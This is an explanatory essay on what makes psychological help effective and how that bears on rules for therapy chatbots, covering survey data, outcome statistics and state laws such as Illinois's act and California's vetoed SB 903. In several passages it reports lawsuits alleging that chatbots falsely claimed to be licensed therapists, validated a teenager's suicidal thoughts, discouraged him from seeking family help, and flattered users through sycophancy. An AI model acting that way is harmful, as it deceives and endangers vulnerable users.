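# Credentials, techniques or relationship: what makes help work, and what safety standards for conversational AI should target

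## Who helps, how helping is measured, and what is in dispute

People in psychological distress get help from licensed therapists, trained lay workers, volunteers and, in the last few years, AI chatbots. Researchers have argued since at least the 1930s about what makes such help work. Some credit the helper's credentials, some the specific techniques the helper uses, and some the way the helper relates to the person. Legislators and AI companies now need an answer too, because each view implies that safety standards for conversational AI should check something different.

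Suppose a 26-year-old woman has slept badly for two months, has stopped seeing her friends and has started to think that nobody would miss her. A licensed psychologist can see her in five weeks, at a price she can barely afford. A volunteer on a listening line can talk to her tonight, and ChatGPT is already open on her phone.

Any of these could turn out well or badly. The psychologist may recognise the risk in that last thought and know how to treat depression, or she may not get on with the psychologist and quit after one visit. The volunteer may give her an hour of real attention, or may miss the danger and offer tips about sleep. The chatbot is free and answers at once, and it may steer her towards help or agree with her that nobody would notice. For many people, seeing a psychologist is not a realistic option. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* reports that over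 70% of people with mental disorders worldwide get no professional treatment.

### What "qualified" covers

People who call a psychologist qualified usually mean that the psychologist has a licence, training, experience and supervision. A licence is legal permission to practise. Like a degree, it is a credential, a formal qualification that entitles someone to do the work. A licence shows that the holder once met a set of requirements, and it gives clients somewhere to complain. Training is what the person has learned to do, which may not include what a particular client needs. Experience is time spent with clients. Supervision means that someone more skilled reviews the helper's cases and can step in when one goes wrong.

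A helper's licence, training, experience and supervision don't always go together. For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich (2025) recruited 17 licensed therapists with 3 to 49 years of practice; thirteen held a master's degree and four a doctorate. All of them would pass the same licence check. A volunteer may have no licence and a few weeks of training, but have an expert review every case. If that volunteer's clients do well, the supervision may deserve part of the credit, so the result is weak evidence of how well a volunteer would do alone.

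Research on helpers without a licence often uses three terms. A lay helper has no professional mental health training and gives help after brief instruction, often under supervision. A paraprofessional is a paid or voluntary helper who lacks the professional qualification for the treatment given. Older studies use this word for such a wide mix of people that it is worth checking who they were. In task-sharing, trained non-specialists deliver a treatment that specialists usually give.

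Chatbots vary at least as much. Scholich sorts them into assistants such as ChatGPT, companions such as Replika (one chatbot that the user customises over time) and character platforms such as Character.ai, where users create chatbots and publish them for others. None of these is purpose-built, meaning designed to deliver mental health support. The terms we use for people's qualifications fit all of them poorly. "Training" a language model means adjusting it to fit data, which differs from teaching a clinician. A model may also have held millions of conversations with unhappy people without anyone recording how they fared afterwards.

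### How many people use chatbots for support

Ten percent of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. Overall, 49% use chatbots. Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

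Other estimates are higher, and most of the variation comes from who was sampled and what the question covered. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who already use generative AI used it for help with their mental health. A poll by Elon University and The Washington Post put the share of Americans at 27%, but Newsday reported that the category included entertainment and romantic chats. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, found that 35% used AI for mental health support at least weekly, in a commercial online panel of 18- to 49-year-olds that does not represent the country. Their invitations didn't mention AI, so the topic did not attract enthusiasts. One review cited in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found estimates ranging from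 3% to 70% of AI users.

The best figure for young people comes from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). In November 2025, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million people, said they had at some point asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The figure was 13.1% a year earlier, when the question was worded slightly differently. Only about one in twelve of the whole sample asked for such advice at least monthly. For England, *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) gives a much lower figure, nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed. McBain and colleagues asked a broad question, which may explain some of that gap, though probably not all of it.

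Use rises with distress. Gawel reports such use among almost half of generative AI users in severe psychological distress. In Ueda and colleagues' survey panel, people with suicidal thoughts had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, who made up 5.5% of the sample.

It is harder to say whether chatbots displace other help. Young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to have consulted a chatbot. Verasight's small poll, *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* (2025), found that 74% of those who used AI for support said they would have someone else to talk to and 17% said they would not. But 28% of the people in the Ueda panel who had used both AI and a human professional thought they had seen the professional less since starting to use AI. In the McBain survey, 63% of the young users had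 told nobody about their use, so a parent or clinician would often have no chance to notice bad advice.

### How researchers measure whether help worked

Most trials rely on symptom questionnaires. The usual one for depression is the PHQ-9, which Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams tested on 6,000 patients in primary care and obstetrics-gynaecology clinics (*The PHQ-9*). Patients score each of nine symptoms from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*, the protocol of a Swedish trial, gives the customary thresholds as 5 for mild symptoms, 10 for moderate, 15 for moderately severe and 20 for severe. It also cites a suggestion that a 5-point change matters clinically.

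Suppose the woman scores 14 in her first week and 8 two months later. Her score has moved from the moderate range to the mild range, and the drop exceeds the 5-point threshold. But the total is not enough to judge safety, because her answer to the ninth item, which covers thoughts of death or self-harm, could have risen from 1 to 2 while her sleep, appetite and energy improved.

Averages hide differences between clients in the same way. If eight clients in ten improve by 6 points and two get worse by 6, the group improves by 3.6 points on average, and reporting only that average would hide the two who got worse. This is why researchers are interested in deterioration, the share of clients who end up reliably worse than they began. Trials built to detect an average benefit are often too small to measure deterioration well, and studying rare disasters such as suicide requires far larger trials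 still.

Dropout is itself an outcome, and it can also distort other measures. People who leave early often don't fill in the last questionnaire, so a treatment that drives away its unhappiest clients can look better than it is. *Dropout and therapeutic alliance* (2010), which pooled 11 studies with 1,301 participants, reports that clients with a weaker bond to their therapist were more likely to drop out. Dropout is harder to interpret with a chatbot, because someone who returns every night may be getting better or becoming dependent on it.

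Asking users whether they felt helped is easy, but it is the weakest of these measures. In the McBain survey, 92% of young users called the advice somewhat or very helpful. McBain and colleagues warn that this may reflect sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

### Reading the statistics

An effect size, written *d*, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. If treated people finish with an average of 9 on the PHQ-9 and untreated people with an average of 12, and the standard deviation is 6, then *d* is 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person is doing better than about 69% of the untreated.

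A correlation, *r*, describes how closely two measures move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square, the "variance explained", is the share of the differences between people on one measure that goes along with differences on the other.

The two can make the same finding look very different. The therapeutic alliance is the bond between helper and client together with their agreement on goals and tasks, and Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, put its correlation with outcome at 0.278. Squared, that is 0.077, so the alliance explains about 8% of the variance. The standard conversion to an effect size is

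*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) = 0.556 / 0.961 ≈ 0.58.

People can make the relationship look trivial by quoting the 8% or decisive by quoting the 0.58. The conversion to 0.58 treats clients as two equal groups, one with strong alliances and one with weak. The average client in the strong group would then do better than about 72% of the weak group. Real alliance scores form a continuum, and splitting a bell-shaped continuum at its middle would give a smaller gap, around 0.45.

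The 8% is a share of the variation in outcomes between clients, not of any one client's recovery. If every therapist in a study built an equally good alliance, the alliance would explain none of the variance, even if no client could have recovered without it. A correlation also does not show whether the alliance causes improvement or results from it.

An ordinary trial that finds "no significant difference" between lay helpers and psychologists may have been too small to detect one. A non-inferiority trial tests whether one treatment is worse than another by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose the margin is 2 points on the PHQ-9, and the lay helpers' clients finish half a point worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 points better to 1.8 points worse. The whole interval is within the margin, so the lay helpers are judged non-inferior. A smaller trial might find the same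 half-point difference with an interval from 2 points better to 3 points worse. That difference isn't significant either, but the trial doesn't show non-inferiority, because a deficit of 3 points remains plausible. The method can still mislead, because researchers can pick a lenient margin, and careless delivery in both groups makes them look alike.

### Common and specific factors

Researchers who debate whether techniques or the relationship make therapy work usually distinguish common factors from specific factors. Common factors are found in all or most therapies. Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019) name the alliance, the client's expectations and a rationale that explains the problem and what to do about it in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*. Specific factors, such as exposure to a feared situation, are particular to one therapy.

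Flückiger and colleagues print part of a therapy session that contains both specific and common factors. The session is a client's fifth in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which aims to change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour, for an anxiety disorder. The client was supposed to keep a diary of situations and thoughts, and calls it "damned silly stuff". The diary is a specific factor because it supplies the thoughts that CBT sets out to change. The therapist doesn't insist on it. He agrees that it is hard work, draws out the client's fear of what an honest look might stir up, asks whether the client's wife is reading the diary, and suggests going in steps. This negotiation over the task is a common factor, since it could have happened in almost any therapy.

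Neither the diary nor the agreement seems likely to have done much alone, because the agreement was about the diary, which would probably have stayed empty without it. McAleavey and Castonguay (2015), in *The Process of Change in Psychotherapy*, accordingly suspect that the distinction between specific and common factors may be a false dichotomy for many face-to-face therapies. People also draw the line in different places. A widely used list of common factors, which Cuijpers and colleagues reproduce, includes therapist expertise and "encouragement to face fears", although exposure is the textbook specific factor.

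Percentages that divide up the credit for clients' change deserve suspicion. A 1992 chart attributes 30% of that change to common factors, 15% to specific techniques, 15% to placebo effects and 40% to events outside therapy. Clinicians still cite the chart as data, but Cuijpers and colleagues point out that its numbers were rough impressions from the literature, with no empirical evidence behind them.

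The alliance is hard to inspect because it develops between two people over time and, as Flückiger and colleagues note, raters cannot code a single reply as "the alliance". Relational behaviours are easier to inspect. These are observable acts by which a helper relates to a person, such as reflecting a feeling, checking understanding or disagreeing tactfully, and raters can count them. Scholich's raters found that therapists working through two scripted scenarios invited the client to elaborate 6.6 times on average, compared with 3.4 for chatbots. The chatbots made 7.4 suggestions, compared with 3 by therapists. These numbers are out of date because the chatbots dated from May 2024, but the same counting method can be used on newer ones.

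### Three targets for a standard

A credential standard would require a licensed professional to provide the help or take responsibility for it. A technique standard would require the product to deliver a treatment that has worked in trials, and to follow it closely and skilfully, which is called fidelity. A relational standard would rate how the system behaves towards people in conversation, such as whether it asks before it advises and whether it can disagree with someone who is upset.

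Actual proposals tend to mix these. Stanford's policy brief *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* addresses credentials by proposing to bar companies from presenting chatbots as licensed, trained or professional therapists. It also addresses behaviour, proposing to curb excessive sycophancy and make chatbots hand people in crisis over to suitable services. Therapeutic products would have a separate designation from general-purpose models. The credentials rule is mild because a chatbot that can't claim a licence can still talk to users, whereas requiring a licensed human, as some US states now do for therapy, would prevent that.

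## The case for requiring a licensed provider

The main argument for reserving therapy for licensed professionals is that it protects consumers. In late 2024 the American Psychological Association wrote to the Federal Trade Commission about "entertainment" chatbots that present themselves as therapists. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the association in *SB 903* (2026), its analysis of a bill on AI and therapy, as saying that consumer protection is the "fundamental purpose of professional licensing".

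### What a licence does

Licensing protects clients partly by excluding people who have not met its requirements. The California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development explains in its analysis of the bill, *SB 903* (2026), that applicants in California must complete a course of education, work under supervision and pass exams before they may practise independently. A licence also has a scope of practice, which limits what the holder may do. For instance, a clinical social worker may offer psychotherapy but may not prescribe drugs.

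Licensees also have a legal duty to keep what clients tell them confidential and, in some circumstances, to report a risk that a client will hurt someone. The Senate committee pointed out in April 2026 that chatbots had no equivalent obligations. Finally, licensees can lose their licences. California runs an online register where anyone can look up a practitioner, file a complaint or sign up for alerts about changes to a licence.

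If the psychologist tells a mutual friend about the young woman's thoughts of death, the woman can sue. She can also complain to the state board, which can revoke the psychologist's licence and so protect other clients. If the listening-line volunteer does the same, the charity can drop the volunteer, who may then join another charity. If a chatbot company leaks her messages, she can sue, but the company has no licence for a board to revoke.

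Supporters of a licensing requirement worry most about chatbots that falsely claim to be licensed. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense use of a chatbot on Character.ai. His mother's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. California law bars people from practising psychology without a licence or posing as psychologists.

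### Why equal average results would not refute the case

Most of these protections matter in the rare cases when something goes badly wrong. So licensing could still be justified even if lay helpers' clients improve as much on average as psychologists' clients.

Suppose, for illustration, that licensed helpers seriously harm one client in 5,000 through misconduct or incompetence, and unlicensed helpers one in 1,000. A trial with 300 clients in each group would average 0.06 such cases in the licensed group and 0.3 in the unlicensed group, or 0.36 in all. The chance of seeing none is about e^(−0.36), or 70%, and the two groups would then look equally safe. But among a million clients, unlicensed helpers would seriously harm 800 more people than licensed helpers would.

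A trial in which no client is harmed is only weak evidence of safety. If none of 300 clients comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about one in 100. At that rate, a trial of that size would have only a 5% chance of seeing no cases. For a trial of *n* clients, the same upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

Trials this small also can't show that a licence prevents disasters, which weakens the case for licensing. Supporters rely on the plausible idea that screening keeps out some dangerous people, and that the rest take more care when they could lose their livelihood. A chatbot has no livelihood to lose, though its maker can lose money, and parents have already sued Character.ai and OpenAI. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, whereas a licensing board checks people before they see a client.

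Some supporters go further and argue that AI can't do the job. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 903, told the Senate committee that therapy works because of "uniquely human qualities" such as empathy, lived experience and trust. This argument supports requiring a human helper, but not necessarily a licensed one, since a volunteer has empathy and lived experience too. The bill's sponsors also wrote that AI tools cannot reliably identify crises or the subtle cues that experienced clinicians notice. Researchers can test that claim, and the results may change with each new model. The accountability argument is stronger because it would still apply to a chatbot that was very good at therapy.

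### Illinois and Nevada

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* became law in August 2025. It forbids any individual or company to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy broadly, covering services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The ban applies to unlicensed humans as well as to AI.

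The act also restricts what licensed professionals may do with AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, and to generate treatment plans if they review and approve them. They need the client's written consent before using it on recorded or transcribed sessions. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or take part in "therapeutic communication" with clients, which includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. An Illinois psychologist therefore couldn't give the young woman a therapeutic chatbot to talk to between sessions, even if the psychologist read every message afterwards, although the young woman could still use ChatGPT on her own.

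The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. Peer support means encouragement and guidance, without clinical intervention, from people who have lived with a mental health condition or recovered from substance use. A volunteer who has been through depression and now listens to others would qualify. A lay helper who delivers a structured treatment for depression, as in task-sharing, seems not to qualify. Read literally, the act would forbid that helper's work unless a licensed professional conducted it, even if the clients did well.

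The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. The amount depends on the degree of harm and the circumstances.

Nevada had acted two months earlier, when Governor Joe Lombardo signed AB 406 on 5 June 2025. It took effect on 1 July. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025), the law bans offering an AI system designed to provide professional mental or behavioural healthcare, or claiming that an AI system can provide it. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) also restricts some uses of AI in public schools and bars certain people from presenting themselves as qualified to give such care.

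According to *AI regulation in Nevada*, a guide from NASW Nevada, the state's association of social workers, the law bars professionals from using AI to provide care directly to a patient, though they may use it to assist their work. AI systems may not use protected clinical titles. The penalty for offering or misrepresenting such a system is up to $15,000 per violation, and a professional who breaks the rules on using AI commits unprofessional conduct.

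Illinois's ban depends on what a service is provided for, while Nevada's depends on what the AI system is designed to do. The difference matters for products such as ChatGPT, because a company that sells an all-purpose assistant can argue, with some justification, that it didn't design the assistant to treat anyone.

### Counting the bans

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists five more states that had joined them by November 2026: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Such counts are less precise than they look, because a "ban" can mean several things. A state might forbid companies from providing therapy through AI or only from advertising it, forbid chatbots from using professional titles, or forbid licensed therapists from handing clients over to AI. A company can't tell from a list of states which of these practices it has to avoid.

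More states have rules about mental health chatbots than prohibit AI therapy. California isn't among Ruder's seven, but in 2025 it enacted AB 489, which prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is providing their advice. Ruder's list also omits Utah and New York, which Wilson Sonsini names as states that had taken steps to regulate AI chatbots by mid-2025.

The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association told the Assembly committee that existing law already bars AI from providing psychotherapy, because nobody may provide or advertise a licensed service without the licence. The American Psychological Association was less sure, and warned that chatbots might fall outside those laws because they aren't human. A statute that mentions AI would close that gap if it exists, but otherwise it would mostly repeat existing law and draw attention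 to it.

### California's SB 903

California nearly joined the list in 2026. Padilla modelled SB 903 on the Illinois act, and the version senators examined in April was about as broad. It would have prohibited anyone from providing, advertising or offering psychotherapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it. It also counted emotional support, reassurance and empathy offered in a clinical or professional setting as psychotherapeutic communication.

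Legislators had narrowed the bill considerably by September. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), defined psychotherapy as services to diagnose or treat a disorder, without the earlier word "improve". It also dropped the references to empathy and reassurance, and no longer counted general wellness guidance as psychotherapeutic communication. The rule on companion chatbots, meaning human-like systems that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, became a marketing rule that barred anyone from advertising or purporting to offer psychotherapy through one.

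Organisations that provide or facilitate psychotherapy faced stricter terms and could use AI only for administrative and supplementary support, such as scheduling or progress notes. Without a licensed professional's review and approval, they couldn't let AI make therapeutic decisions, produce diagnoses or treatment plans, detect emotions, or judge how urgently someone needed therapy. AI could talk with patients therapeutically without that review and approval only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had approved or cleared the tool for that use and the tool complied with federal health privacy law.

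The young woman's questionnaire shows how narrow these distinctions were. An AI tool could have given her the PHQ-9, scored her answers and sent the total of 14 to a psychologist. If she had expressed serious concerns, it could also have suggested that she talk to a licensed professional. But it couldn't have used that score to tell her how soon she needed therapy unless a professional had reviewed and approved that judgement.

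The bill's list of "licensed professionals" also included supervised psychology trainees and social work interns, so even a strict credential law sometimes accepts a person without a full licence who works under someone who has one. Unlike lay helpers, trainees are on their way into the profession, but until they are fully licensed, supervision provides most of the protection for their clients.

The bill was harder to draft than its simple aim suggests. An earlier version defined the "use" of AI as administrative or supplementary support and restricted only those uses. The Assembly committee noticed that this implied no restriction on handing psychotherapy over to AI entirely, and Padilla agreed to amend the bill.

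The bill's sponsors included associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, a union of healthcare workers, and a group representing behavioural health agencies. They argued that companies were already advertising "AI therapists", and that a human who answers to a licensing board should oversee a client's care. Psychologists and therapists also have an economic interest in keeping therapy to themselves, which doesn't make the argument wrong but is a reason to ask for evidence.

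Opponents objected mostly to the bill's effects on legitimate care. Teladoc Health, a telemedicine company, said the bill would restrict intake tools and the AI-powered journals that clinicians use between sessions. It also argued that the bill contradicts SB 243, an earlier law introduced by Padilla. That law requires companion chatbots to respond to users' suicidal thoughts, which Teladoc said a chatbot can hardly do if it isn't allowed to detect mental states. The hospitals and doctors wanted to protect AI tools that help direct patients to the right care. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce warned of reduced access. Some later amendments partly address these complaints, including one that permits recommending a professional.

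The bill passed easily. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records an Assembly vote of 74 to 1 on 30 August and a final Senate vote of 40 to 0 the next day. A press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, gives the Assembly vote as 71 to 4.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a blog post by Azra Bihorac, summarises the veto message. By this account, Newsom objected to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions, and invited further work on preserving professional judgement without the bill's full set of requirements.

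Newsom did sign AB 1979, which, according to Nonalgorithmic, requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs their decisions. It also bars AI from independently performing functions legally reserved for licensees and brings healthcare chatbots under California's medical confidentiality law. The veto therefore didn't make it lawful for AI to practise psychotherapy in California.

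AB 1979 also shows that lawmakers can impose the protections of a licence without requiring the licence itself. It imposes confidentiality on chatbot companies directly. SB 243 requires a plan for users in crisis. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), SB 1119 requires independent audits for companion chatbots that minors use. The power to strike off a provider is harder to copy, because no licensing board has the power to withdraw a model from use.

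### The shortage of therapists

The most common objection to these laws is that there aren't enough licensed providers. The Senate committee cites an American Psychological Association figure that 60% of psychologists can't accept new patients. Padilla's office acknowledges that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers. *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, argues that Nevada may be denying its residents a safe and effective new treatment.

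Supporters can reply that bad help may be worse than none. The Assembly committee describes a lawsuit by the parents of a Texas boy with autism who talked to a fictional psychologist on Character.ai. When he asked about a conflict with his parents, the chatbot allegedly answered that his "entire childhood" had been stolen from him. The parents allege that these conversations made him aggressive and violent towards them. One allegation doesn't establish how often this happens, but it is a reason to require evidence for the claim that a chatbot is better than nothing.

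They also point out that AI can free therapists from paperwork. This would help, but probably not enough for people who can't find or afford a therapist. If a therapist spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week on paperwork and AI halves that, the therapist gains 4 hours on top of the other 32, enough for 12.5% more sessions.

The Reason Foundation's objection depends on whether chatbots are safe and effective, and licensing laws make that harder to find out. SB 903 exempted academic and nonprofit research, so it would have allowed some trials. The Illinois act has no such exemption.

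### Wellness apps and general-purpose chatbots

A ban on therapy gives companies a reason to call their products something else. The Senate committee describes Wysa and Woebot, two purpose-built chatbots that draw on CBT, as unregulated platforms that "do not make medical claims". If calling an app a wellness coach exempts it from the law, a company may avoid testing it on people with depression or screening users for depression, because either would suggest that the app is meant as treatment. Users would then have much the same conversations without the evidence and safeguards that testing and screening provide.

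Lawmakers can make relabelling harder by defining therapy according to what a product does. Illinois comes closer to this, since a service provided to "improve" mental health may be therapy whatever its maker calls it. But read literally, such a broad definition might also cover meditation classes. California's legislators narrowed their definition between April and September, which spared harmless products but made relabelling easier. No wording seems to both exclude harmless products and prevent relabelling.

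General-purpose chatbots are a bigger gap, given that a tenth of American adults already use chatbots for emotional support. Adam Raine's family allege that in the months before his death, ChatGPT validated the 16-year-old's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking their help. An advertising rule like SB 903's might not have applied, because it concerned companies that purport to offer psychotherapy. A ban might even push people towards general-purpose chatbots if it removed only the purpose-built ones. In 2025, Woebot closed its consumer app, which served about 1.5 million people. The Assembly committee attributes this to trouble with FDA authorisation and competition from large language models such as ChatGPT, so state licensing laws weren't the cause. But the closure shows that a purpose-built product can disappear while its general-purpose rivals grow.

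Defenders of licensing can accept most of this. Their laws would still stop a company from exploiting people's trust in a licensed profession, and other laws can deal with chatbots that don't claim to be licensed professionals. This is a reasonable argument for banning false titles and advertising, but a weaker one for forbidding a psychologist to use a supervised chatbot with a client, because a licensed person has agreed to take responsibility.

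### Does licensing raise quality?

Economists have long argued about whether licensing improves services or mainly restricts competition, and it could do both. Entry requirements may keep out incompetent people, but they also make entering the profession slower and more expensive, which leaves fewer practitioners and lets them charge more. Comparing the clients of licensed and unlicensed helpers can't settle the question, because it leaves out everyone who found no helper.

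In a hypothetical town with 1,000 depressed people, 30% of those who get no help recover anyway. Under a strict licensing rule, 300 people see licensed therapists and 60% of them recover. With 180 recoveries in this group and 210 among the 700 who get no help, the total is 390. Under a looser rule, the same 300 see therapists, another 400 see unlicensed helpers with a 45% recovery rate, and 300 get no help. The total is then 180 + 180 + 90 = 450. The looser rule lowers the recovery rate among people who get help from 60% to 51%, but 60 more people recover.

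The looser rule produces more recoveries here only because the unlicensed helpers do better than no help. The strict rule would produce more if fewer than 30% of their clients recovered, and it could also do so if many people left good therapists for cheaper, worse help. Recovery counts also leave out the rare disasters that licensing is supposed to prevent. A useful study would follow whole populations before and after a state changed its rules, and count severe harms and untreated people. The Medical Board of California sought similar evidence when it commented on SB 903. It asked for any studies of how the Illinois act had affected residents, but doubted that enough time had passed to tell.

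Licensing boards also have limited information about how well their licensees work. They check education, supervised hours and exam results before granting a licence, then rely heavily on complaints. A client can report a breach of confidentiality, but may never realise there is anything to complain about after a year of ineffective treatment from a kind, discreet therapist.

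## The case for requiring specific techniques

People who think specific techniques make therapy effective would want to know what a therapist did each week, however kind and discreet the therapist was. They think particular processes keep a disorder going, and a treatment helps by changing them. According to Cuijpers and colleagues, most theories of therapy take this form. Cognitive therapists try to change unhelpful thoughts and behavioural therapists try to change unhelpful behaviour, because they believe these maintain the problem.

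### Exposure for panic, step by step

Suppose a man has had several panic attacks on trains. His heart races, he feels dizzy, and he is sure he is about to collapse. His doctor examined him and found nothing wrong with his heart, but he kept getting off at the next stop whenever an attack started, and lately he has avoided trains altogether.

Getting off brings relief, which makes him more likely to do it again. It also prevents him from finding out whether he was in danger. He would survive if the attacks were harmless, but also if they could make him collapse and getting off prevented it. He therefore can't tell from surviving whether the attacks are dangerous, and he can stay afraid after dozens of them.

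In exposure, people deliberately face what they fear to find out what happens. The therapist first asks the man for an exact prediction, such as "if my heart races and I stay on the train, I will collapse within ten minutes". They then list the things he does to keep himself safe, such as sitting by the door, carrying water and phoning his wife. He has to give these up during the test, or he may conclude that they kept him from collapsing.

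He might start in the therapist's office by running on the spot until his heart pounds. Then he rides a train for 20 minutes and stays on if an attack starts. Afterwards, he and the therapist compare what happened with what he predicted. He repeats the test alone and on busier trains, because what people learn in one setting often doesn't carry over to another.

Staying on the train matters because each attack he gets through is evidence that the attacks are harmless. Suppose he starts out 80% sure that they are dangerous, meaning that he would collapse in half of those he sat through. That puts the odds that they are dangerous at 4 to 1. He would always get through a harmless attack but would get through a dangerous one only half the time, so each attack he sits through without collapsing halves the odds. After four, the odds are 1 to 4, and he should be only 20% sure. If he had got off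 the train all four times, they would still be 4 to 1. Real people don't update this neatly, and many researchers think exposure leaves the old fear in place and builds a competing memory. In either case, avoidance keeps him from learning that his belief is false.

A warm helper who never suggests a test could leave all of this unchanged. The man might feel understood and less ashamed, and look forward to the sessions, but still need his wife to drive him to work. Warmth can even become another way of keeping safe. A sympathetic chatbot is always available, unlike a volunteer, so he could message it during every attack and conclude that it got him through.

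Defenders of techniques can accept that warmth helps. Exposure is unpleasant, and the man may refuse to board the train if he doesn't trust his therapist. Many of them could agree with a description of common factors that Guil, Romero-Moreno and Tejeiro (2023) quote in *Active components in psychotherapy*: "perhaps considered necessary, but clearly insufficient alone".

### Manuals, fidelity checks and lists

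If a technique is what makes therapy work, researchers need to know that clients received it. Two therapists might both say they used exposure when one took the client on a train and the other only talked about trains. Researchers therefore write treatment manuals, which set out what the therapist should do, in what order and why. Raters then listen to recorded sessions to check fidelity. For the man on the train, a rater might judge adherence by whether the therapist got a specific prediction from him, and competence by whether the therapist noticed that he was still clutching his water bottle.

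Manuals also made it possible to list treatments that work. In the 1990s the psychologist Dianne Chambless chaired a task force of the American Psychological Association's clinical division that set criteria for such a list. To count as well established, a treatment generally needed at least two good experiments, by different research teams, showing that it beat a placebo or another treatment, or that it matched an already established one. The researchers had to use a manual or its equivalent and say clearly what kind of clients they had treated. The task force listed treatments for particular problems, so evidence that exposure helps with panic would not put it on the list for depression.

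Chambless also warned against concluding from averages that all therapies work equally well. If exposure beats supportive conversation by *d* = 0.6 for panic disorder and the two tie for four other disorders, the average advantage is only 0.12, but someone with panic disorder would still have good reason to choose exposure. David Tolin went further in his 2010 meta-analysis, *Is cognitive–behavioral therapy more effective than other therapies?*, and argued that CBT should be the first choice for anxiety and depression.

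Robert DeRubeis, a researcher on cognitive therapy, has argued that even if two therapies really were equally effective, that wouldn't show that they work through what they have in common. Two drugs can lower blood pressure equally well, one by removing fluid and the other by relaxing blood vessels.

The technique view is weakest when it assumes that a treatment that works does so for the reason given in its manual. Cuijpers and colleagues stress that a trial can establish that a treatment works without establishing why. The man might recover because he disproved his prediction, or because someone he trusted gave him a plan and some hope. A regulator may not need to know which, provided the whole treatment works. But a developer who wants to shorten the treatment, or deliver it through a chatbot, needs to know what can safely be left out.

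### Why the view suits AI

A developer can write down a technique, build it into a numbered version of a product, and test that version in a trial, much as a company would test a drug. Every user can then get the version that did well. It is also easier to check whether the technique was followed, because the product can keep a transcript of every session, while therapists usually record only some of theirs.

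According to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, the FDA has cleared an app from UpDoc that talks diabetes patients through adjusting their insulin under a plan set by their doctor. A language model handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. Regulators can test the algorithm exhaustively because the same inputs always give the same answer.

Exposure is harder to separate from the conversation. A fixed program could choose the next train ride, but much of the skill lies in what the therapist says when the man begs to get off. A language model may answer that plea differently each time, even within the same version. The developer also has to decide what the model should learn from. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told FDA advisers that his team first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, and got unsafe or ineffective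 responses. Experts then wrote example conversations based on CBT, which the team used to build Therabot, a chatbot it later tested in a randomised trial.

### Therapy software as a medical device

In the United States, the FDA is the natural regulator for the technique view. Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, including a psychiatric one, and the maker's advertising is evidence of that intention. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *AI Claims — Yay or Oy?* warns that words such as "detect", "predict" or "screen" can turn a product into a device even if the company never meant it to be one.

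The FDA sorts mental health software into products that aren't devices, low-risk devices whose requirements it chooses not to enforce, and devices it must review before sale. Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* puts an app that offers a daily coping skill for anxiety in the low-risk group. An app that provides therapy for a specific disorder needs review.

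The FDA already has rules for therapy software without AI that patients use alongside their usual care. According to an FDA official in the agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), makers must validate the software, analyse its hazards, label it properly and run well-controlled clinical trials. They can also submit a change control plan, which describes planned updates and how they will test them, to avoid seeking a new authorisation for each one.

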